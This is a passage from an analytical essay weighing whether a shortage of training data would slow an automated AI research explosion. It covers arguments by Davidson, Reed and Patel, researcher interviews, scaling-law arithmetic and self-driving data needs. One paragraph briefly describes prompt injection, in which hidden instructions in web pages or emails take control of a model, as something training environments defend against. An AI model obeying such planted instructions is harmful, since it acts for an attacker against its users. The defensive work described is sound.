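Reed's objection is stronger for work outside AI companies. Reed (2026) argues in the essay *The Goodhart Singularity* that most tasks have no equivalent of the internet's stock of code. The text people left behind from programming is the work itself, while the text about running a company or negotiating a ceasefire is mostly description and advice. He compares learning from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning method doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

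Davidson agrees that AI companies would have to collect new data for such jobs, but disagrees with Reed about how much they would need and whether they could get it quickly. Reed thinks they would mostly have to sell AI systems to businesses and learn from how the systems perform. Some of the information doesn't exist until then, because nobody knows what customers will choose before they see a product. An AI system inside a data centre could simulate those customers, but it would have to guess their preferences.

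In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel objects that developers need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field. These trajectories are records of experts working through tasks, and Patel thinks models need them before they succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Data companies advertise for very specific skills, including converting old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

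Patel also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He takes this as a sign that data drives progress, because competitors can copy a model's outputs much more easily than its training tricks. But a short lag could also mean that good methods spread quickly through published papers and people changing jobs.

Even if a model needs so many examples, automation can still be worth the cost because, as Patel acknowledges, a company can train the model once and use it in billions of sessions. This works for common tasks but not for jobs where new problems keep coming up.

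Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work. For example, his company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email take control of a model. Designing the attacks takes skilled red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

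McIntyre knows the work at first hand, but his company sells environments, so it benefits if customers believe that expertise is scarce and worth paying for. His account is good evidence that people still limited the supply of environments when he spoke. It is weaker evidence about what automated researchers could do, and he says the situation could change.

### What other researchers expect

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. They invited 182 people, found through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The first author then read the transcripts and grouped similar statements.

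Data came up as a limit on automated AI research in 5 interviews, and compute in 11. One scientist at a leading AI company saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". In 15 interviews, people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. This supports Davidson's concern about the lack of data on research taste.

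Some of the other 20 people may have considered data important but not thought to mention it, because interviewers asked about constraints in general. The sample wasn't random, only 14% of those invited took part, and nobody independently repeated the grouping to check it. The interviews took place a year before Davidson's article, and AI systems have become much better at research since then.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider a shortage of data one of several possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. They think developers might overcome it with simulations, models' own attempts at tasks, and answers that models have improved by thinking longer. If developers can produce such data fast enough to keep pace with growing compute, they expect a shortage to slow progress but not block it.

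That condition is harder to meet in Davidson's scenario, where compute hardly grows and generating data would compete with experiments for chip time.

Genewein and colleagues also describe two obstacles that would undermine Davidson's argument more directly. First, AI trained mainly on human concepts might be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They doubt, for example, that a current model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. In that case, AI might never invent some of the techniques that Davidson worries it would be slow to master. Second, feedback on AI systems' work may not improve as fast as the systems do. Automated researchers could then produce endless training examples without knowing which were good.

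### Learning from fewer examples

Much of the dispute depends on how efficiently AI can learn. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many.

People also learn from what they see and touch. If that counts as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, as Patel suggests, Qwen3 used only a few hundred to a few thousand times as much data. But he points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth are as intelligent as others, so sensory data probably doesn't explain the gap. He also rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is far too small to hold a large model's parameters.

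Larger models learn more from each example, but not nearly enough to close the gap. When a developer divides compute between parameters and text in the best way, the Chinchilla law implies that an infinitely large model could reach the same loss with less text by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the published values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Learning from as little text as people do would therefore take a different learning method, not just a larger model.

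The human brain shows that such learning is possible, though not how long it would take to invent. Davidson thinks an explosion would fit years of research into months, and sees several ways to succeed:

- Researchers could find better training algorithms, although he is unsure whether these would reach human efficiency.
- Models could learn more from material they read while working, without any change to their parameters. He thinks they would need to keep internal "thoughts" that are richer than words.
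- Models could turn a little real data into a lot of synthetic practice.
- Automated researchers could test many entirely new approaches at the same time.

A method that works on code might not work on nursing or sales. Davidson answers that trained models transfer badly between subjects, but the algorithms that train them often transfer well. The algorithm behind AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robots. Davidson would develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then test it on unfamiliar accounting software, old government computer systems and a few physical tasks.

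These cases are good evidence that a method can work in a new field, but not that it can work there with few training examples. Chess and Go both have exact rules, and a program can generate its own practice games. The Transformer works for robots, yet companies still collect hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings to train them.

Reed also doubts that automated researchers could recognise a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing software bugs. Automatic checks may be even more misleading for a simulated negotiation than for code. Davidson's proposal includes some real tasks, which would help. But physical and social tasks give slower feedback, so researchers could try fewer methods on them.

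### Four months of recordings

Davidson calculates how quickly AI companies could gather the data for a job if the whole world cooperated. A thousand people in the same job would record their screens and wear cameras for four months:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 333 \text{ years of experience}$$

This calculates how much work people could record, not how long AI would take to learn the job. It also treats a thousand people working through the same four months as equal to centuries of work. But an accountant recorded from May to August may never prepare year-end accounts, and it may take years to learn whether a manager hired well. Recording a thousand different jobs this way would require a million people.

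Employers may also refuse to share the recordings, which could help competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay employers more than the data is worth to them, or train a separate model that only the employer may use. But he gives an example in which even a profitable deal fails. Three companies that supply sandwich ingredients each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, and the company that held out would get $4 of that because it had the only scarce resource left. When all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3, so that company would do better by holding out. Davidson still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

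Self-driving cars have taken far longer. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience. Taken literally, this means roughly 90 million to 900 million hours. Davidson's thousand people would record about 670,000 hours in four months if they worked full time. A system that learned only as efficiently as self-driving cars would need more than 100 times that much, so Davidson's timetable depends on a much better learning method.

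Some of the delay in self-driving cars had little to do with learning efficiency. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that safety and practical limits on each round of testing slowed progress. AlphaZero didn't face the same safety limits because it could lose millions of games without harming anyone.

Suppose a self-driving car must make a serious mistake less than once in a million hours. Testers would need about 3 million hours without one to be 95% confident that the car meets this standard, which would take a thousand cars about four months of nonstop driving. If they found a fault and changed the system, they might have to start again. A better learning method could greatly reduce the number of human examples a system needs, but it wouldn't shorten this kind of test.
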